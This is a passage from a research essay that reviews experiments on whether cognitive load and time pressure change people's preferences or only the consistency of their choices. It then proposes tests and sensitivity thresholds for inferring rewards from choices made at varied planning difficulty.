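A default toward the sure amount complicates this. If she would take the sure amount 62 per cent of the time without thinking, her log-odds of taking it rise by 0.5 at every offer. She is then equally likely to choose either option at $7.50 when λ is 1 and at $7 when λ is 2, although the gamble is still worth $8 to her. A measured shift in preference under load therefore does not by itself show that rewards have changed.

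### Does load change preferences or consistency?

Olschewski, Rieskamp and Scheibehenne (2018), in *Taxing Cognitive Capacities Reduces Choice Consistency Rather Than Preference*, ran three experiments to separate the two effects: one on risky choices, one on choices between sooner and later rewards, and one on strategic interaction with other people. They varied the mental load on each person with the N-back task (matching each item to the one N places earlier). They then fitted a mathematical model to estimate how far the load had shifted people's preferences and how far it had made their choices less consistent. The model was hierarchical, meaning it fitted individuals and the group together, so estimates for people with erratic choices drew on information about everyone else.

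In all three domains, load mainly reduced consistency, both for individuals and for the group. In his doctoral thesis, *Psychological and cognitive foundations of economics* (2018), Olschewski describes consistency as the extent to which a person's choices follow a single utility function. The log-odds method needs consistency to fall while preferences stay stable, so this result is the most direct evidence in its favour. The result also suggests that the defaults in these tasks were either fairly even or hard to detect, because a model based on a single utility function would tend to register a strongly lopsided default as a shift in preference. Since the effect was only mainly on consistency, load may also have changed preferences slightly.

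Research on differences between people supports the same conclusion. A meta-analysis, *Cognitive abilities affect decision errors but not risk preferences* (2022), compares two explanations of why people with lower scores on cognitive tests seem to take more risks. They may evaluate risks differently, or they may make more errors. The meta-analysis favours the second explanation, and notes that most tasks for measuring risk taking tend to misclassify random choices as risk seeking. However, this evidence is about lasting differences in ability, and temporary mental load may not affect choices in the same way.

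But load does not always reduce consistency. In *Economic rationality under cognitive load*, Drichoutis and Nayga (2018) had 178 students in Athens remember a number while dividing points between two accounts, only one of which would pay out, with equal probability. The number had eight digits for 87 students and one digit for the other 91. Each student made 60 divisions at varying rates of exchange between the accounts.

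Drichoutis and Nayga measured consistency by looking for contradictions between choices. If a student chooses X when she could have had Y with points to spare, and later chooses Y when she could have had X with points to spare, no sensible utility function explains both choices. One of their indices measures how far her budgets would have to shrink for all such contradictions to disappear, and equals 1 if there are none. It averaged 0.94 with eight digits and 0.93 with one, compared with 0.78 for simulated students who chose at random. Drichoutis and Nayga also found no effect of mental load on other measures of consistency or on risk preferences.

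Remembering eight digits did interfere with other tasks. Students solved 39 per cent of multiplication problems when they had eight digits to remember and 56 per cent when they had one. Dividing the points may have needed less memory than multiplying. Students with eight digits to remember recalled them correctly after 37 per cent of the divisions but only 9 per cent of the multiplications, and they could take as long as they liked when dividing the points. The index also gives little weight to small errors, which rarely waste much of a budget. So this result need not contradict Olschewski and colleagues' finding.

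An observer needs the cost weight to change between conditions, but a memory task that makes multiplication harder may not change the cost weight of the choice she cares about.

### Risk taking with a number to remember

The best-known evidence that load changes preferences is Deck and Jahedi's *The Effect of Cognitive Load on Economic Decision Making* (2015). It reviews earlier experiments, in which load tended to go with worse reasoning, more risk aversion and more impatience, and adds two new ones. In the first, people at the University of Arkansas remembered one digit or eight while they did sums and chose between sure amounts and gambles. With eight digits, they chose the gamble 5.4 percentage points less often, from a baseline of 53 per cent. The drop was 7.1 points among the half whose multiplication suffered most.

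Ball, Katz and colleagues (*The effect of cognitive load on economic decision-making*, 2022) repeated this experiment with 198 participants at Virginia Tech. They used the original software, instructions and payments, and registered their hypotheses in advance. Remembering eight digits again made people worse at arithmetic, but they chose gambles only 0.5 percentage points less often, with a standard error of 1.6. For the people most sensitive to load, a Bayesian comparison favoured no effect on risk taking over the original effect by about ten to one.

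The gambles in these experiments allow a further check, because half involved gains and half losses. In one gain problem, a participant starts with $2 and chooses between $10 for sure and an even chance of $22 or nothing. In the matching loss problem, she starts with $24 and chooses between losing $12 for sure and an even chance of losing $22 or nothing. Both problems leave her with a certain $12 or an even chance of $24 or $2. Even so, people took the gamble more than half the time for gains and less than half the time for losses. Noise alone should move both shares toward half, lowering the share of gambles for gains and raising it for losses, while a greater dislike of risk should lower both. The changes below compare each person with herself, with standard errors in brackets.

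| | Share taking the gamble, one digit | Change with eight digits, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Arkansas, gains | 59.5% | −4.8 (3.1) |
| Arkansas, losses | 45.7% | −4.4 (3.5) |
| Virginia Tech, gains | 61.4% | −2.5 (2.1) |
| Virginia Tech, losses | 44.6% | +0.2 (2.3) |

The Arkansas shares fell for both gains and losses, which looks more like a real shift towards the sure option than noise. But none of the four changes is statistically significant on its own, and the Virginia Tech shares hardly changed.

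The sure payment was always on the left of the screen, so the Arkansas participants might have chosen the left-hand option by default when they were under mental load. The same experiment gives some evidence against this. In choices about delay, the early payment was on the left, and people with eight digits to remember took it less often.

The replication is less decisive than it looks. The two estimates differ by 4.9 points with a standard error of about 2.9, so the difference could be chance. The load also lowered arithmetic scores less at Virginia Tech (6.9 points) than in Arkansas (12.2 points). If the effect on risk taking shrank in the same proportion, it would be about 3 points, which the replication cannot quite rule out. Ball and colleagues suspect that the two groups divided their effort differently between remembering the number and making the choices.

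Other experiments have found more risk taking under load, including one in *The effect of cognitive load on economic decisions* (Blaywais and Rosenboim, 2019), in which people bid for lottery tickets. People under load were also more likely to ignore what else they could have done with the money. This planning mistake could raise bids even if load didn't make people like risk more.

An experiment at the University of Heidelberg in 2019 shows how errors can produce this result. 259 people made six choices, each while remembering no digits, two digits or six digits. About 70 per cent of them chose €5 for sure over an even chance of €10, so random errors should have made the group look more willing to gamble. People with a number to remember took the gamble somewhat more often. But the effect weakened or disappeared once the researchers left out people who had forgotten a number, or who had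 taken €5 when they could have had €5.10.

Two of the other choices in Heidelberg suggest that load has different effects on different problems. With six digits to remember, people more often took a gamble that had a lower chance of the larger prize than the alternative and no compensating advantage. They were no more likely to take €5 over €5.10. If one cost weight applied to every choice, errors over a ten-cent difference should have been among the first to increase. Comparing two sure amounts probably needs so little planning that load doesn't make it harder. An observer who combines simple and complicated choices should not assume that a memory task multiplies the planning cost of all of them by the same factor.

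### Four kinds of load compared

Researchers have used many kinds of load, which makes their results hard to compare. Deck, Jahedi and Sheremeta (2017), in *The Effects of Different Cognitive Manipulations on Decision Making*, tested four of them on the same 120 people. In three conditions, participants remembered an eight-digit number, remembered a pattern of dots, or did an N-back task with spoken letters. In the fourth, they had no memory task but only 3 seconds to choose between two options, instead of 21. They made 20 decisions under each load and 20 with no load.

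In the risky choices, the sure amount was between $11 and $20, and the gamble always paid slightly more on average. All four loads made people choose the sure amount more often. Time pressure affected behaviour most and the dots least, although the evidence that the four loads differed was weak for risky choices. People who became more cautious under one load also tended to do so under the others, which suggests that the loads work in a similar way.

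This agreement does not show whether tastes changed. Since the gamble always had the higher average payoff, anyone who cared mostly about averages would usually take it, and noise in her choices would make her look cautious. In the table with the $20 gamble, she would always be in the top row.

Deck and colleagues tried to rule out noise with control questions that had an obvious answer. In one, the gamble paid either $2 or $7 more than the sure amount. Most people still answered these questions sensibly under load, and Deck and colleagues conclude that they were not choosing at random. But moderate noise hardly affects easy questions, so it could make someone look noticeably more risk averse on harder questions even though she passes the controls. For example, suppose she cares only about average payoffs and her cost weight rises from 1 to 1.5. On the control question, where the gamble is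 worth $4.50 more on average, her share of correct choices falls from 99 to 95 per cent. On a question where the gamble is worth $1 more, her share of gambles falls from 73 to 66 per cent.

The noise explanation also fits the finding that load most affected people who had scored well on a test that rewards checking one's first answer. Such people probably choose more consistently when nothing distracts them, so load can reduce their consistency more. Deck and colleagues instead take the finding as evidence that load suppresses deliberate thinking and leaves people with an impulsive, more cautious response. That response could be a default that leans towards the sure amount, and a fixed default would not harm the log-odds method.

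Load might also make people misjudge amounts of money. Ball and colleagues mention a theory in which people dislike small gambles because they perceive payoffs imprecisely. For example, someone unsure of the size of an amount could adjust it towards a typical amount, which reduces large prizes most. Suppose she can have $8 for sure or an even chance of $20. When she can concentrate, she treats the $20 as $17.60, so the gamble seems worth $8.80 and she takes it. Under load she treats it as $15.20, so the gamble seems worth $7.60 and she takes the $8, even though she values money exactly as before. Olschewski's thesis gives this idea some support, because people made similar errors when estimating numbers and when pricing lotteries. Such misperception would still mislead the log-odds method, since it changes what each option seems to be worth.

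For small gambles and a memory task, it is reasonable to assume that load leaves attitudes to risk roughly unchanged. The experiment that models consistency separately supports this, as does the largest attempt to repeat the main contrary result. But even a small change may matter to an observer who magnifies small differences. The Virginia Tech data are compatible with a fall of up to about 3.6 points in the share of gambles, or 0.14 in log-odds. If a shift of that size came from anything other than the cost weight, the error in an inferred reward would be about 0.3 with inverse cost weights of 1 and 0.5, and 1.4 with inverse weights of 1 and 0.9. The larger error exceeds plan B's advantage over plan C in the pension example.

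A three-second limit is harder to defend. It produced the largest changes in behaviour and the most errors on the control questions, and many people could no longer identify even simple patterns. Someone with so little time may not read both options, and her choice may then depend on which one she saw.

### Patience

The evidence on delay is more contradictory. In their first experiment, Deck and Jahedi asked people to choose between $100 at one date and a slightly larger sum later. When people had eight digits to remember, they took the early payment 4.1 percentage points less often, so they seemed more patient. Noise cannot explain this, because people took the early payment only about a third of the time to begin with, and noise would have raised that share. Doubling the cost weight, for example, would have raised it from 32 to 41 per cent.

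However, these choices were hypothetical, and participants earned $12 whatever they chose. Deck and Jahedi think this explains the result. In their second experiment, mental load made people less patient about money, but not less patient about consumption goods or more likely to choose unhealthy snacks. A general preference for immediate pleasure should have affected all three.

At Virginia Tech, mental load changed the share of early payments by only −0.7 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.6. For the people most sensitive to load, the Bayesian comparison was close to even, so it does not clearly support either the original result or the absence of an effect. Some earlier experiments that Ball and colleagues list found more impatience, and others did not.

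The second experiment's result could be a real change in patience, but noise would also produce it if most people preferred to wait. Only Olschewski and colleagues separate the two possibilities, and they find mainly a loss of consistency. This is weak evidence because it comes from one set of experiments, and the others disagree even about the direction of the effect. An observer inferring how much people value later rewards should not assume invariance here. She could at least choose payments so that people take the early one about half the time without load, because noise would then not systematically favor either payment.

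### Generosity

Much of the debate about generosity concerns time pressure. As Deck and colleagues recount, Rand and others reported in 2012 that people in a hurry contribute more to a shared fund, and took this as evidence that people are instinctively cooperative. Tinghög and others failed to replicate the effect in 2013, and a later study of theirs found no effect of time pressure on altruism. In 2015, Recalde and others argued that errors could explain the 2012 result.

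Errors can look like generosity. Suppose everyone has $10 and wants to contribute $2, but people who make a mistake contribute a random amount, averaging $5. If 10 per cent of people make mistakes without time pressure, the average contribution is $2.30. If 30 per cent make mistakes when hurried, it is $2.90. If everyone wanted to give $8 instead, the same increase in mistakes would lower the average from $7.70 to $7.10, and the experimenter would conclude that people are selfish by instinct. Games in which the selfish choice is to give nothing are especially prone to this problem, because a selfish person can only err by giving too much.

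Missed deadlines make these results even harder to interpret, because excluding the people who miss them can create a difference between conditions through selection alone. Bouwmeester and colleagues raised this possibility about their large replication. Deck and colleagues also excluded risky choices and allocations that people didn't make in time, but this probably matters less because few of these decisions were missing and the same people took part in every condition.

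In their experiment, people chose between an equal split and an unequal one. They could give up a little to help or harm another participant, gain a little at the other's expense, or gain a little while the other gained more. Time pressure had no clear effect on how often people chose to help, and neither did remembering letters or eight digits. People helped more often while remembering dots.

Load did seem to make people more spiteful, most of all when they had to remember a number. But without load nobody had paid to harm anyone, so random mistakes under load could only raise the measured level of spite. Spiteful choices remained very rare, and Deck and colleagues treat them as weak evidence.

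Schulz, Fischbacher and colleagues (2014) found a larger effect in *Affect and fairness*, using a game in which one person decides how much money to give to another, who has no say. People gave more while they matched spoken letters with earlier ones. Schulz and colleagues chose this mental load to strengthen the influence of emotion, and interpret the result that way. If they are right, the load changed the reward for giving, or at least the person's default.

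Strombach et al. (2016) studied how generosity depends on the relationship between giver and recipient. Under high mental load, men distinguished less between people close to them and people they hardly knew, while women changed very little. Strombach et al. suggest that men under load simplified the problem by ignoring how close the recipient was. If so, the men overlooked closeness rather than caring less about their friends, but a reward inferred from their choices would still be biased. Strombach et al. had not expected a difference between men and women, and Deck and colleagues found none in their own tasks, so the result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

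These experiments do not show that time pressure or mental load reliably changes how much people care about others, but they do not show that it stays the same either. The effects vary with the load, the game and the people. Time pressure is the riskiest way to make such choices harder, because it can cause both random contributions and missing data. An observer who used it would have trouble telling whether a person contributed out of generosity or because they were rushed.

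### Strategic choices

In games where the best move depends on what others will do, load can also change how people reason about the other players. According to Ball and colleagues, one earlier experiment found that load makes people less sophisticated in such games, while another found no consistent relationship. Someone who stops asking what her opponent will do still wants the same things, but she may be looking fewer steps ahead, which is different from planning with a higher cost weight.

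The type of load may also matter. Deck and colleagues describe an experiment by Cappelletti and others in which one person proposed how to divide a sum and the other could reject the proposal, leaving both with nothing. People offered more under time pressure, but having to remember a number did not raise offers. A higher offer might come from generosity, fear of rejection or a mistake, and the offer alone does not show which. Deck and colleagues note that the argument about errors in the shared-fund game could also apply here.

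Olschewski and colleagues found that mental load mainly made strategic choices less consistent, as it did choices about risk and delay. This supports the assumption that people want the same things whether or not they are busy. But to use the log-odds method in a game, an observer must also know that load doesn't change people's beliefs about their opponents. Someone who expects a tough opponent when she has time to think, but has no particular expectation when she doesn't, will make different offers in the two conditions even if her rewards are the same.

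## How should difficulty be varied, and can invariance be tested?

The experiments on load and time pressure do not justify assuming that goals stay fixed when a task gets harder. But an observer can design her comparison so that little besides the planning cost changes, and then check the choices for signs that something else changed.

The experimenter should randomize the difficulty of each choice and tell participants so, so that they have no reason to take sixty pages of terms as a sign that the insurer is hiding something. Every person should face every level, because averaging over different people distorts log-odds, and because someone who quits halfway can then be excluded from all the conditions instead of only the hard one. The outcomes and the total time must be the same at every level. If the hard session runs an hour longer, an insurance plan that involves paperwork becomes less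 attractive for reasons unrelated to planning. One solution is to give every decision the same fixed amount of time and have anyone who finishes early wait.

Someone who sees the same three plans again may repeat her earlier answer. Alós-Ferrer, Ritschel and Achtziger (2022), in *Cognitive Load in Economic Decisions*, faced this problem when they studied voting under mental load. They changed the payoffs slightly without changing their ranking, renamed the options and rearranged the rows. In two of the experiments, each exact set of payoffs appeared once with load and once without, with unrelated rounds in between. This pairing suits the log-odds method, because an option's place on the page affects the default, and the default cancels only if the same layouts appear at every difficulty level.

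The levels should also be far apart. The table gives results for the pension example when the easy condition has a cost weight of 1 and the observer sees 1,000 choices at each of two levels. In the last column, the harder condition also makes plan B worth 0.1 more to the agent.

| Cost weight in the harder condition | Standard error of the 3 to 1 ratio | Error in B's inferred reward |
|---|---|---|
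| 1.11 | 4.4 | −0.90 |
| 2 | 0.8 | −0.10 |
| 4 | 0.5 | −0.03 |

A wide gap in difficulty therefore helps with noise, and it also helps with bias if goals change no more than they would across a narrow gap. But a very hard condition may change goals more, so she should add a level in between. The third level also lets her test the assumptions.

### The straight-line test

Let x_d be the list of log-odds of each option against plan C in condition d, b the same list for the default, and u the list of rewards relative to C. With a divergence cost,

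x_d = b + u/λ_d.

This is the choice rule derived earlier, written for all the options at once. As the cost weight changes, the log-odds can move only parallel to u. If the rewards and the default stay the same, the log-odds from all the conditions must therefore lie on one straight line. The observer can check this without knowing the rewards, the default or the cost weights. She also knows the order the points should follow along the line, from the easiest condition to the hardest.

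Suppose she adds a third condition to the pension example, with a cost weight of 4. The log-odds are then −0.166 for A and −0.261 for B. The last column of the table shows what she would see if B's reward rose from 1 to 2 in both harder conditions.

| | A against C | B against C, rewards fixed | B against C, B's reward raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 1 | 2.084 | 0.489 | 0.489 |
| λ = 2 | 0.584 | −0.011 | 0.489 |
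| λ = 4 | −0.166 | −0.261 | −0.011 |

With fixed rewards, A's log-odds fall by 1.5 and then by 0.75, while B's fall by 0.5 and then by 0.25. The ratio is 3 to 1 both times, so the three points lie on a line. When B's reward rises, B's log-odds do not change in the first step and fall by 0.5 in the second. A line through the two outer points would put B's log-odds at 0.156 in the middle condition, but they are 0.489.

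With 1,000 choices in each condition, the gap of 0.333 has a standard error of about 0.1, so a test at the usual 5 per cent level would detect it more than nine times in ten. If B's reward had risen by only 0.25, the gap would be 0.083 and the test would miss it about six times in seven. An observer comparing the two easier conditions would still estimate B's reward as 0.75 instead of 1. A straight line is therefore weak evidence of invariance unless there are very many choices.

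More options and levels make the test stricter. With n options and m levels, requiring the log-odds to lie on a straight line imposes (n − 2)(m − 2) equations. Three options at three levels give one equation, and five options at four levels give six. With only two options or two levels there is nothing to test, because any two points lie on a line.

### Changes in goals that leave the line straight

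Some changes in reward pass the test however much data there is. Suppose B's reward grows in proportion to the added difficulty, so that in condition d it is 1 + k·(λ_d − λ_1), where k is any fixed number. With λ_1 = 1, B's log-odds against C are

log(q(B)/q(C)) + (1 + k·(λ_d − 1))/λ_d = [log(q(B)/q(C)) + k] + (1 − k)/λ_d.

The right-hand side describes an agent whose reward for B is always 1 − k and whose default leans more towards B. The two agents make the same choices at every level of difficulty.

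With k = 1, for instance, B is worth 1, 2 and 4 in the three conditions, but its log-odds stay at 0.489, so the points form a perfect horizontal line. The observer concludes that B is worth no more than C, and that an agent who didn't think would take A 13 per cent of the time, B 54 per cent and C 33 per cent.

She can't expose this by making the task so hard that thinking is nearly impossible and reading the default off the choices. B's reward grows as fast as the cost weight, so its effect on the log-odds never fades, and the choices approach the false default instead of the true one. Adding money to an option at each level doesn't help either. She could learn the ratios of the cost weights that way, if money is worth the same at every level, but the log-odds are still a straight-line function of 1/λ_d.

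If the same pattern continued down to a cost weight of zero, the false reward, 1 − k, would be what B is worth when planning took no effort. An observer could then use it to predict what the agent would choose under those conditions, but not to infer what B is worth to someone reading the one-page table.

### What a bent line can mean

A bent line shows that at least one assumption is false, but not which one. The quadratic cost considered earlier bends the line even though the agent's rewards and default stay the same. A default that changes with difficulty can also bend it, as can pooling data from people who differ.

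There are independent reasons to doubt the cost formula. *Attention elasticities and invariant information costs* (2021) shows that under the Shannon cost, the elasticity of attention, which measures how sensitive an agent's attention is to incentives, must be the same at every level of incentives. The paper proposes a more general cost that lets the elasticity vary. *Attention and Social Learning* (2026) reports behaviour that conflicts with posterior-separable costs, a broad family that includes the Shannon cost. Some participants studied a grid for at least ten seconds, when they could have saved time by moving on at once, and then followed the information they had from elsewhere. Under posterior-separable costs, it is not optimal to study the grid and then disregard the result. With the same goals, this behaviour can make sense if information becomes more costly the longer one looks,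 because an agent may start looking and give up before reaching a firm view.

To check the cost formula separately, the observer can keep difficulty fixed and remove an option. With a divergence cost, removing plan C leaves the odds of A against B unchanged, as long as the default odds between them also stay the same. In the one-page condition, A's share should then rise from 75 to 83 per cent. In the earlier example with the quadratic cost, the agent takes the three options 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the time in the easy condition. Removing the last option should raise A's share to 62.5 per cent if the cost is a divergence, but to 60 per cent if it is quadratic.

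Lipnowski and Ravid give a general version of this check for costs of information. They link an action to a menu if the agent sometimes takes that action from that menu. Each closed loop of links yields an equation that the choices must satisfy if the assumed cost is right. Plans A and B form such a loop, since the agent sometimes takes each of them from both the full list and the shortened one. Establishing that the data fit the cost requires checking a set of loops from which all the others can be built, not just a few convenient ones.

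If the choices pass this check at every level of difficulty and the line still bends, a change in the rewards or the default becomes the more likely explanation. The observer has no good reason to attribute the bend to the agent's goals if the choices fail the check.

### A weaker test for an unknown cost

An observer who doesn't want to commit to any formula can use the inequality derived earlier for a single unknown cost, which requires that expected reward never falls as planning gets easier. She can check whether any rewards satisfy it for every pair of conditions, excluding rewards that are the same for every option, because those always satisfy it.

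Suppose she sees these choice shares at four levels of difficulty.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Harder | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| Easier | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Easiest | 35% | 40% | 25% |

In the first step towards easier planning, ten percentage points move from B to A, so A must be worth at least as much as B. In the next step, ten points move from C to B, so B must be worth at least as much as C. In the last, five points move from A to C, so C must be worth at least as much as A. Only equal rewards satisfy all three. But an agent with equal rewards has no reason to change its choices when planning gets easier, so something other than the weight on a fixed planning cost must have changed.

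Comparing neighbouring levels is enough, because if expected reward rises at each step, it also rises over any number of steps. For longer lists of options, a standard linear program can search for suitable rewards.

This test is much weaker than the straight-line test. With n options, it can fail only if there are at least n + 1 difficulty levels, because with fewer levels some unequal rewards always satisfy every inequality. Three options at three levels therefore always pass, even for the agent that failed the straight-line test when B's reward rose. Even when failure is possible, the test will miss many changes in goals.

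Related tests of costly attention are often just as easy to pass. *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning* (2025) shows that, in one of Dean and Neligh's experiments, Caplin and Dean's first condition, that people make the best use of what they have learned, requires only that they choose each action at least as often when it is correct as when it is not.

### Did the load make planning harder?

If an agent makes the same choices with and without a memory task, its preferences may be so strong that the added load doesn't matter, or the task may not have affected its planning. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues propose using response times, rather than choices, to tell whether a load worked. They argue that a successful load makes people answer faster in complicated decisions.

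In their model, each decision comes from either a quick intuitive process or a slow deliberate one, and load makes the intuitive process more likely to decide. Suppose the intuitive process takes 2 seconds and the deliberate one 4. If load raises the intuitive share of decisions from 25 to 50 per cent, the average time falls from 3.5 to 3 seconds. Keeping a number in mind also slows every response, perhaps by 0.2 seconds, but the average is still lower than before. In a simple laboratory task, the two processes might take 0.4 and 0.6 seconds. The same change in shares then saves only 0.05 seconds, which is less than the delay, so load raises the average time.

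Seven experiments with 628 people mostly support this. In one, people ran imaginary firms and chose how much to produce. Those who had to remember a seven-digit number took 9.4 seconds on average to decide, against 13.2 for those with nothing to remember. When each person made decisions both with and without the number, the times were 9.9 and 14.9 seconds. An easier task, adding two single digits, shortened decisions by less than a second. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues suggest that these differences could measure how strong a load is.

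The check failed in some cases. Remembering a pattern of dots did not speed up people who voted for a single candidate (21.6 seconds against 21.7), although it sped up the same people when they could approve several. In a quicker task, people chose between two urns of coloured balls. When intuition and careful reasoning favoured the same urn, people who had to say random digits aloud took longer than people without a load (1.6 seconds against 1.1).

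The load clearly changed what people chose in only two of the seven experiments. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues explain this by noting that load can also disrupt the intuitive process, so a shift towards intuition need not produce more intuitive choices. A load that shortens thinking without changing the choice shares doesn't help the log-odds method, which uses only changes in those shares.

Faster answers are consistent with a higher cost weight, because in the sampling version of the pension example the agent considers fewer plans when planning is harder. But an agent that cared less about the outcome would also think less, so response times have the same V/λ ambiguity as choices. People might also hurry to answer before they forget the number, in which case load would have made their time more valuable. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues think this unlikely, partly because responses also got faster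 in the urn experiment, where the extra task earned no money. But participants there had to keep up the extra task to be paid for their choices, so they still had a reason to protect it.

The check also doesn't work for every way of making a task harder. A deadline forces people to respond sooner, and sixty pages take longer to read than one, however little thought the reader gives them.

### Experiments where the rewards are known

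The most direct way to test the method is to use it where the experimenter has set the rewards and can compare them with the inferred ones. He, Jain and Lieder (2022), in *Have I done enough planning or should I plan more?*, ran an experiment close to this. People guided a spider through a web of circles, each hiding a gain or a loss, and scored the sum along their route. Before moving, they could click on a circle to reveal its value, but each click lost them points. The clicks made planning visible and gave it a known cost in the same units as the reward.

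He and colleagues independently varied the cost of a click and the size of the stakes. A click cost 1 or 5 points, and the circles held either large amounts (−1,000 to 100) or small ones (−6 to 6). They randomly assigned 208 people to the four combinations, 52 to each, for 35 rounds.

| | Average clicks, price 1 | Average clicks, price 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Large amounts | 5.69 | 5.58 |
| Small amounts | 2.59 | 0.64 |

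The price mattered only when the amounts were small. To see why, suppose someone faces a simpler choice: she must step on one of two hidden circles and can look at one first. With the small amounts, looking raises her expected score by 2 points, so it is worthwhile at a price of 1 but not 5. With the large amounts, looking raises her expected score by 160 points, far more than either price, mostly by helping her avoid the loss of 1,000.

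The two conditions with large amounts would therefore be useless for inferring rewards from varied difficulty, because planning hardly differed between them and the method would have to divide by a difference close to zero. The conditions with small amounts are more promising, but people who click less than once per round mostly choose their route without information, so their choices reveal more about the default than about the rewards.

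He and colleagues used the clicks to study how people learn how much to plan, and did not try to recover the rewards. To recover them, an analyst would have to treat the hidden amounts as unknown, infer their ratios from the routes people took at each price, and compare the result with the true amounts. Charging points makes the imposed part of the cost separable by construction, but three features of the experiment would make the rewards hard to recover. Each person faced only one price, so the analyst could not cancel an individual's default. The price is per circle, not per unit of divergence, so the log-odds formula does not apply and the analyst would need a model of the search. Thinking also has a cost beyond the price. If a click takes effort worth 1 point, prices of 1 and 5 points become total costs of 2 and 6, so planning is three times as expensive at the higher price, not five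 times.

People also needed practice to learn how much to plan. Over the 35 rounds, they clicked more and more when the amounts were large, and less and less when they were small. Early rounds may therefore not show their best level of planning, so an observer should let participants get used to each level of the task before she starts recording. He and colleagues also left out 15 people who never clicked. When amounts were small and clicks were expensive, never clicking may well have been the best policy, so dropping such people can exclude some who fit the model best.

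Felso (2024), in *Developing and Validating a Model-Based Method for Measuring People’s Subjective Planning Costs*, used a similar web to test recovery itself, but of costs instead of rewards. After each click, participants had to wait for a period that was the same for every circle, plus a period that grew with the number of steps ahead the circle lay. In one condition, the waits were 7, 12 and 17 seconds for circles one, two and three steps away. Each of the 335 participants also completed a block without waits as their own baseline, and Felso counterbalanced the order of the blocks with and without waits.

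Felso then fitted a model of planning with known rewards and tested whether it could identify which people had faced a high imposed cost. It was right 70 per cent of the time for the cost of looking further ahead and 51 per cent for the fixed cost per click, where guessing would give 50. People clicked less when there were waits, 1.7 times per round instead of 3.6, but the number of clicks was not reliably related to the length of the fixed wait. In simulations, several versions of the cost function were also hard to tell apart. The rewards were known in all this work, so an observer who must infer rewards and costs together should expect to do worse.

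The waits discourage planning mainly because they delay the end of the session, so someone who plans less can leave sooner. Fixing the total time would therefore have removed most of the planning cost that Felso wanted to impose. Felso instead adjusted the points people started with so that average pay per hour was roughly equal across conditions. This deals with differences in pay but not in tiredness or boredom. Charging points instead of imposing waits, as He and colleagues did, avoids the problem.

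### How large a change in goals would reverse the conclusion?

Since no test rules out every change in goals, the observer should report how much the goals could change without invalidating her conclusions. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, derive exactly how far behaviour can depart from an assumed model before the error in the inferred reward exceeds a given limit, and find that very mild departures can cause very large errors.

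For the log-odds method the calculation is short. Let h be the amount by which the hard condition changes the log-odds of one option against another through any route other than the planning cost, such as a change in reward or in the default. The true reward gap in the easy condition is then

(observed change in log-odds + h)/(1/λ_1 − 1/λ_2).

The conclusion about which option is better reverses if h is negative and larger in size than the observed change. The observer can therefore state this threshold without knowing the cost weights. She converts the threshold to a change in reward by multiplying it by λ_2, in units where λ_1 is 1. The table does this for the two original pension conditions. Its third column uses the lower end of a 95 per cent confidence interval, based on 1,000 choices in each condition.

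| Conclusion | Log-odds shift that reverses it | Same, allowing for sampling error | Change in relative reward that reverses it, if λ_2 = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is better than C | 1.5 | 1.24 | 3 |
| A is better than B | 1.0 | 0.77 | 2 |
| B is better than C | 0.5 | 0.19 | 1 |

The conclusion that A is better than B reverses only if reading the sixty pages makes B gain more than 2 units relative to A, the whole inferred gap between them. Sampling error aside, that seems a large effect for a long document to have. The conclusion about B and C is more fragile, because it reverses if reading the sixty pages makes B lose more than 1 unit relative to C.

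Ratios are even less robust. If B gained only half a unit under load, its true reward in the easy condition would be 1.5, and A's advantage over C would be twice B's, not three times. So an observer might be justified in reporting the order of the plans but not the sizes of the gaps between them.

Experiments on load suggest which shifts are plausible. The largest shift consistent with the Virginia Tech data on gambles is about 0.14 in log-odds. If the sixty pages caused a shift of that size, all three conclusions would still hold, though the one about B and C would hold only narrowly after accounting for sampling error.

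If the planning cost weight is r times as large in the hard condition, the relative reward must change by more than r − 1 times the inferred gap to reverse a preference. This threshold equals the gap when the cost weight doubles and three times the gap when it quadruples. Making the hard condition harder gives no extra protection if goals change in proportion to the added difficulty, a pattern the straight-line test cannot detect.
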